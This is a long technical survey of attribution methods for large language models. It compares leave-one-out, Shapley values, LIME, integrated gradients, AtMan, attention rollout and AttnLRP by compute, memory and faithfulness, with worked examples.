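# Memory- and compute-efficient explanations for large language models

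## What an attribution is and what it costs to compute

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of an input, each component of a model or each training example contributed to one of the model's outputs. With a large language model, the output is text, and the usual question is which parts of the prompt led to it. Someone who asked for a summary of a contract may want to know which clause a sentence in the summary is based on. Someone whose software agent has done something odd may want to find the line in a web page that caused it. The other common form of explanation is the rationale, which is either text the model writes to explain itself or a small subset of the input that a selection procedure picks out as sufficient for the output.

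Neither idea is new, and neither takes much compute or memory for small models. For large ones, the standard ways of computing an attribution run the model many more times than ordinary use does, or use far more memory, and these demands grow with the size of the model and the length of the text. Researchers have proposed many methods that need less compute or memory, but they disagree about how much faithfulness is lost. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, as opposed to how convincing it looks. They also disagree about whether compute and memory demands are what keep explanations out of use.

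### How a model reads a prompt

A model receives a short prompt: "The library closes at six. Late books cost ten cents a day. Parking is free. What is the fee for a late book?" It answers "Ten cents a day."

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The length of that list is the model's hidden size. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every list in two steps. The first step, attention, adds information from earlier tokens. Each token has a query, each earlier token has a key and a value, and the match between query and key sets a weight. The weighted sum of the values is then used to update the token's list. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights, so each head in each layer produces a square table of weights with one row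 and one column per token. At the position where the model is about to write "Ten", some head may well put most of its weight on "ten cents" in the second sentence. The second step, the feed-forward block, transforms each token's list separately.

After the last layer, the model has a probability for every possible next token. A run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the intermediate values the model computes are called activations. To write an answer, the model repeatedly appends one token and runs again, keeping the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them.

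Scoring an existing answer is easier than generating it. The model computes a probability for the next token at every position, so a single forward pass over the prompt and answer gives the probability of each answer token. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability of the whole answer, which most attribution methods try to explain. The tokens included in the sum are called the target span.

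A backward pass starts from the answer's log-probability and applies the chain rule back through the layers to the embeddings. The resulting gradient contains the rate at which the log-probability would change with a small change in each activation and each number in each embedding.

### Five classic methods

The plainest method deletes something and looks at what happens. Let a source be any unit of input that receives one score, here a sentence. With question Q, context C and response R, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of source sᵢ as

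log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ).

Suppose the model gives "Ten cents a day" a probability of 0.8 with the full prompt and 0.02 without the sentence on late books. That sentence scores ln 0.8 − ln 0.02, or about 3.7. If deleting the sentence on parking leaves the probability at 0.8, that sentence scores zero. For d sources, the method needs d + 1 forward passes, one with the full prompt and one with each source deleted.

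Leave-one-out fails when information is repeated. If we add a fourth sentence, "The overdue fee is ten cents a day", deleting either statement of the fee doesn't change the answer, because the other one remains. Both score zero, although the answer depends on them.

Shapley values deal with this case. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. Add the sources to an empty prompt one at a time, in a random order, and note how much each raises the log-probability on arrival. A source's Shapley value is that rise, averaged over all orders. If v(S) is the answer's log-probability when only the sources in S are present, then

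φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks source i. In the four-sentence prompt each notice of the fee arrives before the other in half of the orders, so each gets half of the 3.7. The price is one forward pass for every possible subset, 2^d in all. In their survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact values at about 20 features. Beyond that one samples random orders. The estimate is unbiased and its variance falls in proportion to the number of orders, but every order costs about d more passes.

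LIME also removes random groups of sources, using M masks that each set which sources to keep. It records the model's output for each mask and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to masks close to the full prompt. The fitted coefficients are the scores. The user chooses M, and the method takes M forward passes. KernelSHAP does the same with a specific set of weights, under which a fit over all possible masks returns exactly the Shapley values. In practice, it also uses only a sample of the masks.

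Input-times-gradient multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient and sums the products, without removing any of the input. This takes one forward and one backward pass. The gradient is the slope at a single point, so the score can understate a feature's effect. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises f by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so input-times-gradient assigns the feature little importance. The same can happen when a model gives its answer a probability close to 1, because a small change to the embeddings of "ten cents" then barely changes that probability.

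Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline input x′, for instance one with every embedding set to zero, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

On the same function this gives the full 0.993, and in general the scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, typically with 20 to 300 steps that each take a forward and a backward pass. The scores depend a good deal on the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly and a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to x₂, and both attributions are correct relative to their baselines.

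These methods are old by the standards of the field, but they are still the ones that existing tools offer. *LLM Attribution Classes*, part of the manual for the open-source interpretability library Captum, lists single-feature ablation, exact and sampled Shapley values, LIME and KernelSHAP for language models, and a separate wrapper for gradient methods.

### Counting operations

During a forward pass, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P parameters needs about 2PT operations to process T tokens. Liu and colleagues take this estimate from earlier work on how models scale.

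For a model with 70 billion parameters and a context of 50 sources of 100 tokens each (5,000 tokens in all), one forward pass takes 2 × 70×10⁹ × 5,000, or 7×10¹⁴ operations. Leave-one-out needs 50 passes, each over the 49 remaining sources, which takes 2 × 70×10⁹ × 100 × 50 × 49, or about 3.4×10¹⁶ operations, 49 times as many as the single pass. This count leaves out the question and the answer, which are short, and the pass over the full context, which the model has already made in order to answer. An Nvidia A100, a common data-center chip with a nominal peak of about 3×10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish the single pass in a little over two seconds and the leave-one-out passes in nearly two minutes. These times assume that the chip never idles and that the model fits on it, but a model this large does not fit on one A100.

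Gradient methods also require a backward pass. If a method needs gradients only for the input, and not for the weights as in training, each parameter again takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The table applies these rules to the same example. The LIME row assumes 1,000 masks that keep half of the sources on average.

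| Method | Passes | Operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1.4×10¹⁵ |
| Leave-one-out | 50 forward | 3.4×10¹⁶ |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and as many backward | 2.8×10¹⁶ to 4.2×10¹⁷ |
| LIME | 1,000 forward | 3.5×10¹⁷ |
| Exact Shapley values | 2⁵⁰ forward | about 4×10²⁹ |

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute here. Integrated gradients overtake leave-one-out in compute at 25 steps, near the bottom of the usual range. Input-times-gradient takes only a twenty-fifth of the compute of leave-one-out, but both gradient methods need more memory.

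### Counting bytes

If the same model has 80 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and 64 attention heads per layer, and every number is stored in 16 bits (two bytes), the weights take 140 GB. Any use of the model requires this memory.

Ordinary inference needs little memory beyond that. Layer 41 uses the output of layer 40 but not that of layer 39, so the program can overwrite old activations as it goes. The hidden state at one layer, 5,000 lists of 8,192 numbers, takes 82 MB. At any moment the program needs only this hidden state and some scratch space, plus the key-value cache if it is going to generate more text.

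A plain backward pass cannot discard activations like this. The derivative of a product a × b with respect to a is b, so computing it requires keeping b. Attention multiplies activations by other activations, so the gradient for the values needs the attention weights, and the gradient for the attention weights needs the values. In the feed-forward block, the derivative of the nonlinear function depends on the input it received in the forward pass. The backward pass starts at the last layer and uses the first layer's activations last, so each layer's activations have to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer.

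Storing one hidden state per layer takes 80 × 82 MB, about 6.6 GB. This is manageable, but the queries, keys, values and feed-forward activations inside each layer raise the total several times over. The attention tables take much more memory. Each has 5,000 × 5,000 entries, so 64 heads take 3.2 GB per layer and all 80 layers take 256 GB, nearly twice as much as the weights. On cards with 80 GB of memory, the weights fill almost two and the attention tables would need four more. Half of the entries are zeros because a token cannot attend to later tokens, but a plain implementation still stores the full table.

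Two well-known techniques reduce this memory use. Gradient checkpointing stores only some activations, say the 6.6 GB of hidden states, and recomputes the rest one layer at a time during the backward pass, which takes roughly as much compute as one more forward pass. Fused attention computes the attention table in small blocks, using each block immediately and never storing the whole table, and the backward pass can rebuild the blocks the same way. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both in an attribution method built on a modified backward pass. Its extra storage grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the arithmetic of attention still grows with the square of that length.

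Some methods, however, need the attention table itself. The algorithm in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) reads the attention weights of every layer. Pan, Liu and colleagues note that storing these weights takes memory proportional to the number of layers times the square of the text length, unless they are recomputed as needed. Other researchers have dropped the backward pass, mainly to save memory, and developed methods such as AtMan that use only forward passes.

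### Three directions of growth

The memory and compute needed for an attribution grow with the number of model parameters, the length of the context and the length of the answer. How much each factor matters depends on the method.

The computation in each pass grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so every method takes ten times the arithmetic on a model ten times the size. This matters most for methods that need many passes, namely the removal methods (leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME) and integrated gradients. The parameter count grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the hidden size, but the hidden states stored for a backward pass grow with the number of layers times the hidden size. A backward pass therefore adds less memory, relative to the weights, on a large model than on a small one. Removal methods need hardly any memory beyond what inference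 already takes, whatever the model's size.

With a longer context, leave-one-out needs more passes, and each pass processes more tokens. Doubling the example's context to 10,000 tokens and 100 sources therefore quadruples the computation, from 3.4×10¹⁶ to 1.4×10¹⁷ operations. Exact Shapley values would need 2¹⁰⁰ passes instead of 2⁵⁰. If the original 5,000 tokens are divided into 10 sources instead of 50, leave-one-out needs only 10 passes, but the attribution is less precise. Gradient methods need the same number of passes at any context length. Doubling the context doubles their operations under the 2PT rule but quadruples the size of any stored attention tables, from 256 GB to about 1 TB.

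The 2PT rule also flatters long contexts, because it counts only work that involves parameters. Comparing every query with every key and summing the values adds about 4T² times the hidden size in each layer. At 5,000 tokens that is some 6.6×10¹³ operations, under a tenth of the forward pass. At 50,000 tokens it would be 6.6×10¹⁵, nearly as much as everything else together. (Code that skips the zeros above the diagonal halves both figures.)

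The length of the answer matters least for removal methods, as long as they score the whole answer in one pass, because a longer answer then only lengthens the text they process. Not all software does this by default. Captum normally replays the answer token by token to reproduce the generation process faithfully, and offers the single pass as a faster option that may give slightly different values. It also limits generated answers to 25 tokens by default, which is enough for "Ten cents a day" but not for a model that reasons for several thousand tokens before it replies.

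Methods that explain one output token at a time are slow on long answers. An answer of M tokens requires M separate attributions, each over a text of N tokens, so the work grows with M × N. Pan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours for one answer of 5,000 tokens. Gradient methods can avoid this repetition by summing the log-probabilities of the output tokens and running a single backward pass from the sum, but the result no longer shows which source mattered for "Ten" and which for "day".

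### Measuring faithfulness

Scores that take less memory or compute are useful only if they still describe the model, so every proposal includes a test of faithfulness. Four measures recur in this literature, and together they compare the scores with three different references.

The deletion test checks a ranking against the model's own behavior. It removes or masks the highest-ranked tokens step by step, rescores the original answer after each step and plots the result. A good ranking makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area under it is better. Papers on language models usually call this score RISE, after the image-attribution method it was introduced with. If each sentence of the library prompt is one step and the answer's score falls from 1 to 0 when the fee sentence is removed, a ranking that puts that sentence first has an area of 0.17 and one that puts it last has 0.83. Real tests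 use finer steps. Pan and colleagues use 20, so that a long prompt does not need thousands of passes, and Liang and colleagues rescale the log-probability so that the full prompt counts as 1 and the fully masked prompt as 0. The insertion test does the reverse, starting from an empty input and adding the top-ranked tokens back. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, reports both tests. A known concern with all such tests is that a half-masked prompt may resemble nothing the model saw in training.

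The deletion score depends only on the order of the attribution scores. It is the same whether the fee sentence gets 90 percent of the total attribution and the other two sentences get 5 percent each, or the fee sentence gets 40 percent and the others get 30 percent each. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) distinguishes these cases by adding to the deletion curve, at each step, the gap between the share of the attribution that remains and the share of the answer's score that remains. The first set of scores gets 0.22 and the second gets 0.47, and lower is better here too. MAS still uses the model's behavior under masking as the reference, but it requires the sizes of the scores to match that behavior as well as their order.

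That description follows Liang and colleagues. Pan and colleagues print a formula that uses the share of attribution already removed instead of the share that remains. Because the largest scores are removed first, the removed share averages at least one half over the steps. The curve plus the gap is never smaller than the removed share, so the printed formula could not give a value below one half, yet Pan and colleagues report values as low as 0.128. The error is therefore almost certainly in the printed formula, and the two papers' MAS figures appear to be comparable.

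Recovery rate uses a reference from outside the model. Benchmark builders plant known evidence in a long text, such as a sentence that gives "the special magic number" for some word, and then ask about it. Recovery rate is the share of planted tokens among the highest-scored tokens, usually the top 10 percent of the input. This cutoff can limit the recovery rate. If the evidence makes up a fifth of the text, the top tenth can include at most half of it. Liang and colleagues allow 20 or 30 percent on tasks with long chains of evidence. The planted evidence is what a careful reader would need to answer the question, but it may not be what the model used.

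Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 48 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several passages. AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backward through the network, captured all of the supporting facts within its token budget in 87.5 percent of cases, the highest rate of the seven, but it had the worst deletion score on the same questions.

The last measure is agreement with leave-one-out, which suits methods designed to approximate it. Liu and colleagues first compute exact leave-one-out scores with the target model, the model whose output they want to explain. A statistical test for outliers then picks out the few sources with unusually high scores. The approximate method ranks all sources, and its ranking is graded by average precision. For each outlier, they compute the share of outliers among the sources ranked at or above it, then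 average those shares. Two outliers in first and fourth place give (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. The final figure is the mean over all examples. Any errors leave-one-out makes, such as with the twice-stated fee, are also in the reference. Exact scores also take a lot of compute. To limit it, Liu and colleagues cut the articles in one dataset to ten paragraphs and, in another, dropped every paper with 60 or more paragraphs.

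## Explaining without a backward pass

*ATMAN* (2023) was written by Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Aleph Alpha, a German company that sells access to its own language models. They argued that the extra memory a backward pass needs keeps explanations of large models out of production. Backpropagation, they wrote, "allocates almost twice as much GPU memory as the forward pass". To offer gradient-based explanations, a company that sizes its hardware for forward passes would have to leave about half of each GPU's memory empty during normal use or run a second copy of the model elsewhere, and they considered both options uneconomical.

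Methods that perturb the input don't have this memory problem, but Deiseroth and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand forward passes per explanation. Users can run far fewer passes if they accept noisier scores. AtMan (attention manipulation), the method Deiseroth and colleagues propose, takes one forward pass per token.

### Turning down the attention to one token

Each attention head computes a raw score, q·k/√d, for how well one token's query q matches another token's key k, where q and k are lists of d numbers. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total for the row, so that the weights in a row add up to one. AtMan changes the raw scores just before the softmax.

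The method first runs the model unmodified and records the loss on the target, which is the average negative log-probability of the target tokens. It then picks one token in the prompt and multiplies every raw attention score that involves this token's key by 1 − f, in all heads of all layers. The paper uses f = 0.9, which leaves a tenth of each score. The model runs again, and the increase in loss is the token's attribution. Repeating this for every token in a prompt of n tokens takes n runs after the first.

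Deiseroth and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target "fries". The unmodified model has a loss of 1.72 on "fries", which corresponds to a probability of about 18 percent. The token "burgers" gets the highest score of any token in the prompt, 14.2. Turning down the attention to that token lowers the probability of "fries" to below one in a million.

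This is close to leave-one-out, except that the token stays in the prompt and its values don't change. The paper argues that the model therefore never receives the unnatural input that deletion produces. In a parameter sweep on images, partially suppressing tokens worked better than masking them completely, and changing every layer worked better than changing only one. The paper suggests that information may get around a single altered layer through the skip connections, which carry each token's list past the attention step.

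Suppressing one token at a time fails when information is repeated, as leave-one-out does with the twice-stated library fee. This happens very often in images, because one object covers many patches and the model treats each patch as a token. AtMan therefore suppresses similar tokens together, measuring similarity by the cosine between their embeddings, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. When it suppresses a token, it also multiplies the raw scores of every other token whose similarity s to that token is at least 0.7 by 1 − f·s. A token with similarity 0.8 keeps 28 percent of its raw scores, and one with similarity 0.6 keeps all of them.

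With the library prompt, this would suppress "ten" and "cents" in both fee sentences at once, so the loss should rise where leave-one-out showed no effect. But two copies of the same word have the same embedding in a model such as GPT-J, which adds position information only later. They trigger the same suppression and get the same score, so AtMan cannot show which sentence the model relied on.

### When suppression adds weight

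Multiplying a raw score by 0.1 moves it toward zero, so a score of 5 falls to 0.5 but a score of −5 rises to −0.5. Softmax then gives the token with the negative score more weight than before.

How often this matters depends on the other scores in the row. A token that rises from −5 to −0.5 still gets almost no weight if some of the others are well above zero, but it can receive most of the weight if they are all negative. Softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row, so training does little to determine where zero lies. The table shows two rows of three scores that differ only by such a constant, so the first token starts with the same weight in both.

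| Raw scores | Original weight of first token | Its score × 0.1 | Its score + ln 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| −1, −2, −3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The term "suppression" is accurate only for positive scores. Since AtMan applies the same factor in every head and layer, a single run can reduce attention to a token in some heads and increase it in others. The attribution is the change in loss under this mixture, and it can be large because the model was made to attend to something it normally ignores. In the paper's examples, suppressing "soccer" or "math" does shift the continuation away from that subject, as intended, but this is evidence only about the usual net effect across heads.

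Adding ln 0.1 to the score, as in the last column of the table, fixes this problem. It cuts the token's share relative to the others to a tenth, whatever the score's sign. Deiseroth and colleagues tried addition in an appendix for a related reason, which is that a token whose score is multiplied by zero still gets weight, because e⁰ is 1. They found addition more natural in principle. On images it did slightly better than multiplication when they suppressed single tokens and slightly worse when they suppressed similar tokens together, so they kept multiplication.

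The version of AtMan that Aleph Alpha's customers use differs slightly from the one in the published tests. According to *Explanation*, the manual page for the company's explanation service, the default is to add the logarithm of a control factor of 0.1 to the scores. The alternative setting still multiplies, but appears to shift the scores by the lowest one in the row first. Suppression of similar tokens is off by default.

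### The 2023 tests

The text experiment used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about short paragraphs in which annotators marked the answer. The paragraphs average 153 tokens and the answers average 3.4. The main baseline was a method by Hila Chefer and colleagues, which combines the attention tables of all layers with gradients and backward relevance scores.

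| Method | SQuAD, mean average precision | OpenImages, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |
| Chefer | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Input-times-gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 |

Average precision here is the share of the total attribution that falls on the marked tokens, not the ranking metric of the same name. On SQuAD, spreading the attribution evenly would score about 2 percent. Every method scores far higher than that, and AtMan and Chefer are nearly equal, though Chefer has slightly higher recall.

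AtMan's lead is larger on OpenImages, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. The test ran MAGMA, a model that feeds images into a language model, on 27,871 images. The marked objects fill 56 percent of the average picture, so an explanation spread evenly over the image would score about 56. Chefer's 58.3 is therefore barely above chance, and AtMan's 65.5 is a modest success. The authors also chose f and the similarity threshold with a sweep on a sample of OpenImages, and they report running the rival methods largely unchanged.

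AtMan scored 64.8 with the 13-billion-parameter version of MAGMA and 63.6 with the 30-billion-parameter version, which shows that it still works at that size. Both benchmarks compare AtMan's explanations with what a person marked, and don't test what the model does when the marked part is removed. They were chosen for "pure information recall", where the part a person marks should mostly match the part the model relies on.

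### Memory saved and time spent

Memory use is a stronger argument for AtMan than these scores. On one A100 with 80 GB, Deiseroth and colleagues ran AtMan and Chefer on models of increasing size, with inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens. AtMan's memory use stayed close to that of a plain forward pass. Chefer needed more than twice as much and ran out of memory on the larger models and longer inputs. Limiting Chefer to as few gradients as possible did not change the outcome. Even input-times-gradient, the gradient method that used the least memory, added more than 50 percent and failed before 34 billion parameters. According to Aleph Alpha's *AtMan* code repository, the image example needs one RTX 3090, a 24 GB gaming card, while the Chefer and gradient examples need an A100.

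Gradient checkpointing is the standard reply to this argument, but it does not always save enough memory. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which advocates a backward method, reports a test of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on four A100s with 40 GB each. A perturbation method like AtMan could handle the model's full context of 4,096 tokens, but the paper's own method ran out of memory even with checkpointing. The weights took up 140 of the 160 GB, and the test ran without fused attention, which increases memory use more for a backward method than for a forward one.

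AtMan saves memory but takes more time. In a test that Deiseroth and colleagues call realistic, they explained a 144-token image within a prompt of about 165 tokens, running 16 perturbed copies at once. This took one to three seconds of total computing time, roughly ten times as long as Chefer. The runs are independent, so splitting them across idle machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time.

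The factor of ten applies only to short prompts. A prompt of 1,024 tokens needs 1,024 runs, and each run also takes longer. For the 70-billion-parameter example with 5,000 tokens of context, one run per token takes 3.5×10¹⁸ operations, a hundred times as many as leave-one-out over 50 sources. An A100 running at its nominal peak would need more than three hours to complete them.

The obvious remedy is to suppress larger units. The AtMan paper split an employment contract of about 500 tokens into about 50 chunks and suppressed each whole chunk in turn. When asked which country the contract was based on, the model answered "United States", and AtMan highlighted the clause that mentions Michigan. Aleph Alpha's service also works this way, and by default it picks a unit that gives around 30 scores. At this level AtMan takes about as much computation as leave-one-out, so its remaining advantage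 is that it leaves the text intact.

AtMan does have one speed advantage. Each perturbed run gives the loss on every target token, so the same runs can show which parts of the input mattered for the first word of an answer and which mattered for the last. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each target token.

### How AtMan fared against later methods

Achtibat and colleagues included AtMan in a broad comparison in 2024. Their faithfulness test zeroes out token embeddings, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measures the area between the two curves. A larger area is better, and random relevance scores give an area near zero.

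| Test | AtMan | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia | 3.31 | 10.93 | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment of film reviews | −0.20 | 2.50 | −0.01 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.70 | 6.19 | 0.01 |

AtMan did no better than chance on film reviews. (An appendix to the same paper gives −0.05 instead of −0.20, but the conclusion is the same.) It did well on question answering. With Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, on a newer version of SQuAD, AtMan's highest-scored token was in the marked answer 86 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for AttnLRP. Its positive scores overlapped with the answer more than those of any other method, 0.83 against 0.72.

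Achtibat and colleagues developed a competing method, but they tuned AtMan's suppression factor for each model, and these results fit how AtMan works. If an answer appears in only one place in the text, the model loses it when attention to that place is suppressed. The sentiment of a review is spread over many words, most of which the model doesn't need, so suppressing any one of them probably changes little. The 2023 tests covered only information recall, so they could not have revealed this weakness.

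Using only forward passes does not explain the low scores. KernelSHAP, which also needs no gradients, reached 4.71 on the same ImageNet test with 2,000 samples per image. Achtibat and colleagues did not run it on the language models because it would have taken too much computation.

### Other methods that use only forward passes

Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), takes a single forward pass. It averages the attention tables of all heads in a layer, adds an identity matrix to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the results layer by layer. The product estimates how much of each input token has reached each position in the top layer. Averaged over heads, the tables of the 70-billion-parameter example take only 50 MB per layer, or 4 GB in all. The same paper proposes attention flow, which treats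 the attention weights as capacities in a network of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each input. Its running time grows with the square of the depth times the fourth power of the text length, which makes it impractical for long prompts.

Rollout is weak because it ignores the model's output probabilities, and it also leaves out the values and the feed-forward blocks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the hidden states develop. Rollout was designed for classifiers and works poorly on models that generate text. Deiseroth and colleagues adapted it by appending the answer to the prompt, and it scored 23.1 on SQuAD, compared with 73.7 for AtMan. In Achtibat and colleagues' Wikipedia test, it scored −3.49, clearly worse than random.

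Two other methods need only the model's next-token probabilities. In *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, Cífka and Liutkus (2022) gave a model the last token before the target, then the last two, and so on. At each length, they measured how far the prediction was from the one made with full context. A token's score is how much adding it reduces that difference. In a passage that ends with a woman "mortally afraid of birds", adding "owl" and "swoop" produced large changes.

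In effect, this uses one of the many orders that a Shapley value averages over, the one that starts next to the target and works backward. If the library prompt states the fee twice, the later sentence gets nearly all of the credit. Cífka and Liutkus warn that a high score doesn't mean a token is important in isolation, since the score measures only what the token adds to the text after it. N runs cover every target position in a document of N tokens. Moving the starting point k tokens at a time cuts the number of runs by a factor of k but makes the scores coarser.

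*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces tokens instead of deleting them. It picks 30 percent of the tokens at random and replaces them with words predicted by RoBERTa, a small language model, which keeps the text fairly natural. If the target's probability drops, it raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the scores of the others. It repeats this until it can replace the 70 percent of tokens with the lowest scores and the target remains among the model's top three predictions. Zhao and Shan report more faithful scores than seven other methods, including integrated gradients, LIME and rollout, on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. However, their prompts averaged only 35 to 50 tokens, and every output token needs its own series of runs.

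### Running AtMan with fused attention

Serving software now commonly uses fused attention. The best-known version, from Tri Dao and colleagues' *FlashAttention* (2022), saves both time and memory. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that it runs two to three times faster than a standard implementation. But the fused routine discards the raw scores almost as soon as it computes them, so AtMan has no table of scores in which to multiply a column. Achtibat and colleagues switched FlashAttention off to run AtMan.

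AtMan's scaling can be done without the attention table. A raw score is the product of a query and a key, so multiplying a key by 0.1 multiplies every score in its column by 0.1. A program can scale the key first and then call the fused routine. It can also suppress similar tokens together by giving each key its own factor. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) describes a method that edits keys with learned matrices to make a model attend more to marked parts of a prompt. The method works with FlashAttention because it never needs the attention table, and AtMan's scaling is a simpler case of the same operation.

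The additive version takes a little more work, because scaling a key can't add a constant to its scores. An IBM toolkit amplifies or dampens parts of a prompt by adding the logarithm of a factor to their scores through the attention mask, the table that normally blocks later tokens. This requires a fused attention routine that accepts arbitrary numbers in the mask. If the routine doesn't, a program can append a number to every query and key so that the product of the two appended numbers is the constant.

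Either way, the operator has to change the model's code. A customer who reaches the model only through an interface cannot do that unless the provider offers it, as Aleph Alpha does. Context length probing and ReAGent work with any attention software, provided the interface returns token probabilities. Fused attention is a serious obstacle only for rollout, which needs the attention weights themselves, so the server has to compute them a second time outside the fused routine.

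## Explaining in one modified backward pass

Achtibat and colleagues consider perturbation methods such as AtMan too slow and energy-intensive for large models. They prefer backward methods, which score every token in the same pass, so a longer prompt makes the pass longer but doesn't add passes. They consider memory use an easier problem because gradient checkpointing can reduce it.

Input-times-gradient needs only one backward pass, but its scores are poor. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, also takes one backward pass but propagates relevance scores instead of gradients.

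### Dividing a score among its inputs

LRP starts with the output to be explained, usually a token's logit (its raw score before softmax converts it to a probability), and takes this value as the output's relevance. It then works backward, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it. Under the principle of conservation, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of the inputs adds up to the output value.

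For example, in a network of three neurons, two inputs with values 0.6 and 0.2 feed an output neuron through weights of 2 and −1. Their contributions are 1.2 and −0.2, which add up to z = 1. The output neuron then applies the function used earlier to show the weakness of gradients, f(z) = 1 − e^(−5z), and outputs 0.993. LRP divides this 0.993 in proportion to the contributions, so the inputs get 1.192 and −0.199. The negative sign means the second input lowered the output.

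Input-times-gradient multiplies the same contributions by the slope of f at z = 1, which is 0.034. It gives 0.040 and −0.007, which add to 0.034 instead of 0.993. Only the scale is wrong with a single output neuron, but in a larger network each path shrinks by a different factor, so the ranking of the inputs can be wrong too.

Conserving relevance doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, so a good rule also has to reflect what the operation does. Giving each input half of the 0.993 would still conserve relevance, but it would hide that one input raised the output and the other lowered it.

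### Why plain gradients fail in deep transformers

A backward pass multiplies the local slopes of many layers together. In a deep network, the resulting gradient can differ sharply between two nearly identical inputs, even when the outputs are almost the same. Researchers call this gradient shattering, and Achtibat and colleagues attribute much of the noise in gradient-based scores to it.

Normalization causes a more specific problem by making input-times-gradient scores cancel out. Transformers repeatedly rescale each token's list of numbers to a standard size. Llama models do this with RMSNorm, which divides the list by the square root of its mean square. For the list (3, 4), the divisor is 3.54, so the first number becomes 0.849. When input-times-gradient is used to explain that 0.849, the 3 gets a score of 0.543 and the 4 gets −0.543. These scores cancel because doubling both inputs would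 leave the output unchanged. The same happens with longer lists, so the scores just before a normalization step add up to almost exactly zero, whatever the output is.

### AttnLRP's rules

AttnLRP, short for attention-aware LRP, has a rule for every operation in a transformer. Achtibat and colleagues derive the rules by replacing each operation with a straight-line approximation,

fⱼ(x) ≈ Σᵢ Jⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ,

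where Jⱼᵢ is the slope of output j with respect to input i, and bⱼ is the constant left over. If output j has relevance Rⱼ, input i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Jⱼᵢ xᵢ × Rⱼ / fⱼ(x).

A very small number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero. The constant bⱼ absorbs its share of the relevance, so that share is not propagated further.

In a linear layer, the slopes are the weights, so the rule divides relevance in proportion to weight times input, as in the three-neuron example. A function with one input and one output, such as f in that example, passes all its relevance to its input.

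**Softmax.** The slope of an attention weight sⱼ is sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) with respect to its own raw score and −sⱼsᵢ with respect to another token's score xᵢ. When these slopes go into the general formula, sⱼ cancels and leaves

Rᵢ(score) = xᵢ × [ Rᵢ(weight) − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ(weight) ].

For raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the others have none, the scores receive 0.67, −0.24 and 0. These add up to about 0.42, and the constant absorbs the other 0.58.

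The rule therefore breaks conservation at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax over N zeros still gives every token a weight of 1/N, which no input can account for. Earlier versions of LRP assigned all of the relevance to the inputs, so a raw score of zero could receive some, and the next step back would divide by that zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on a passage about Mount Everest, relevance values reached about 10¹⁵, compared with at most 4 under their own rule.

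The softmax rule shares a weakness with AtMan's multiplication. Adding the same constant to every raw score changes the explanation but not the model's output. For example, raw scores of −1, −2 and −3 produce the same attention weights as 2, 1 and 0, but the first score would receive −0.33 instead of 0.67.

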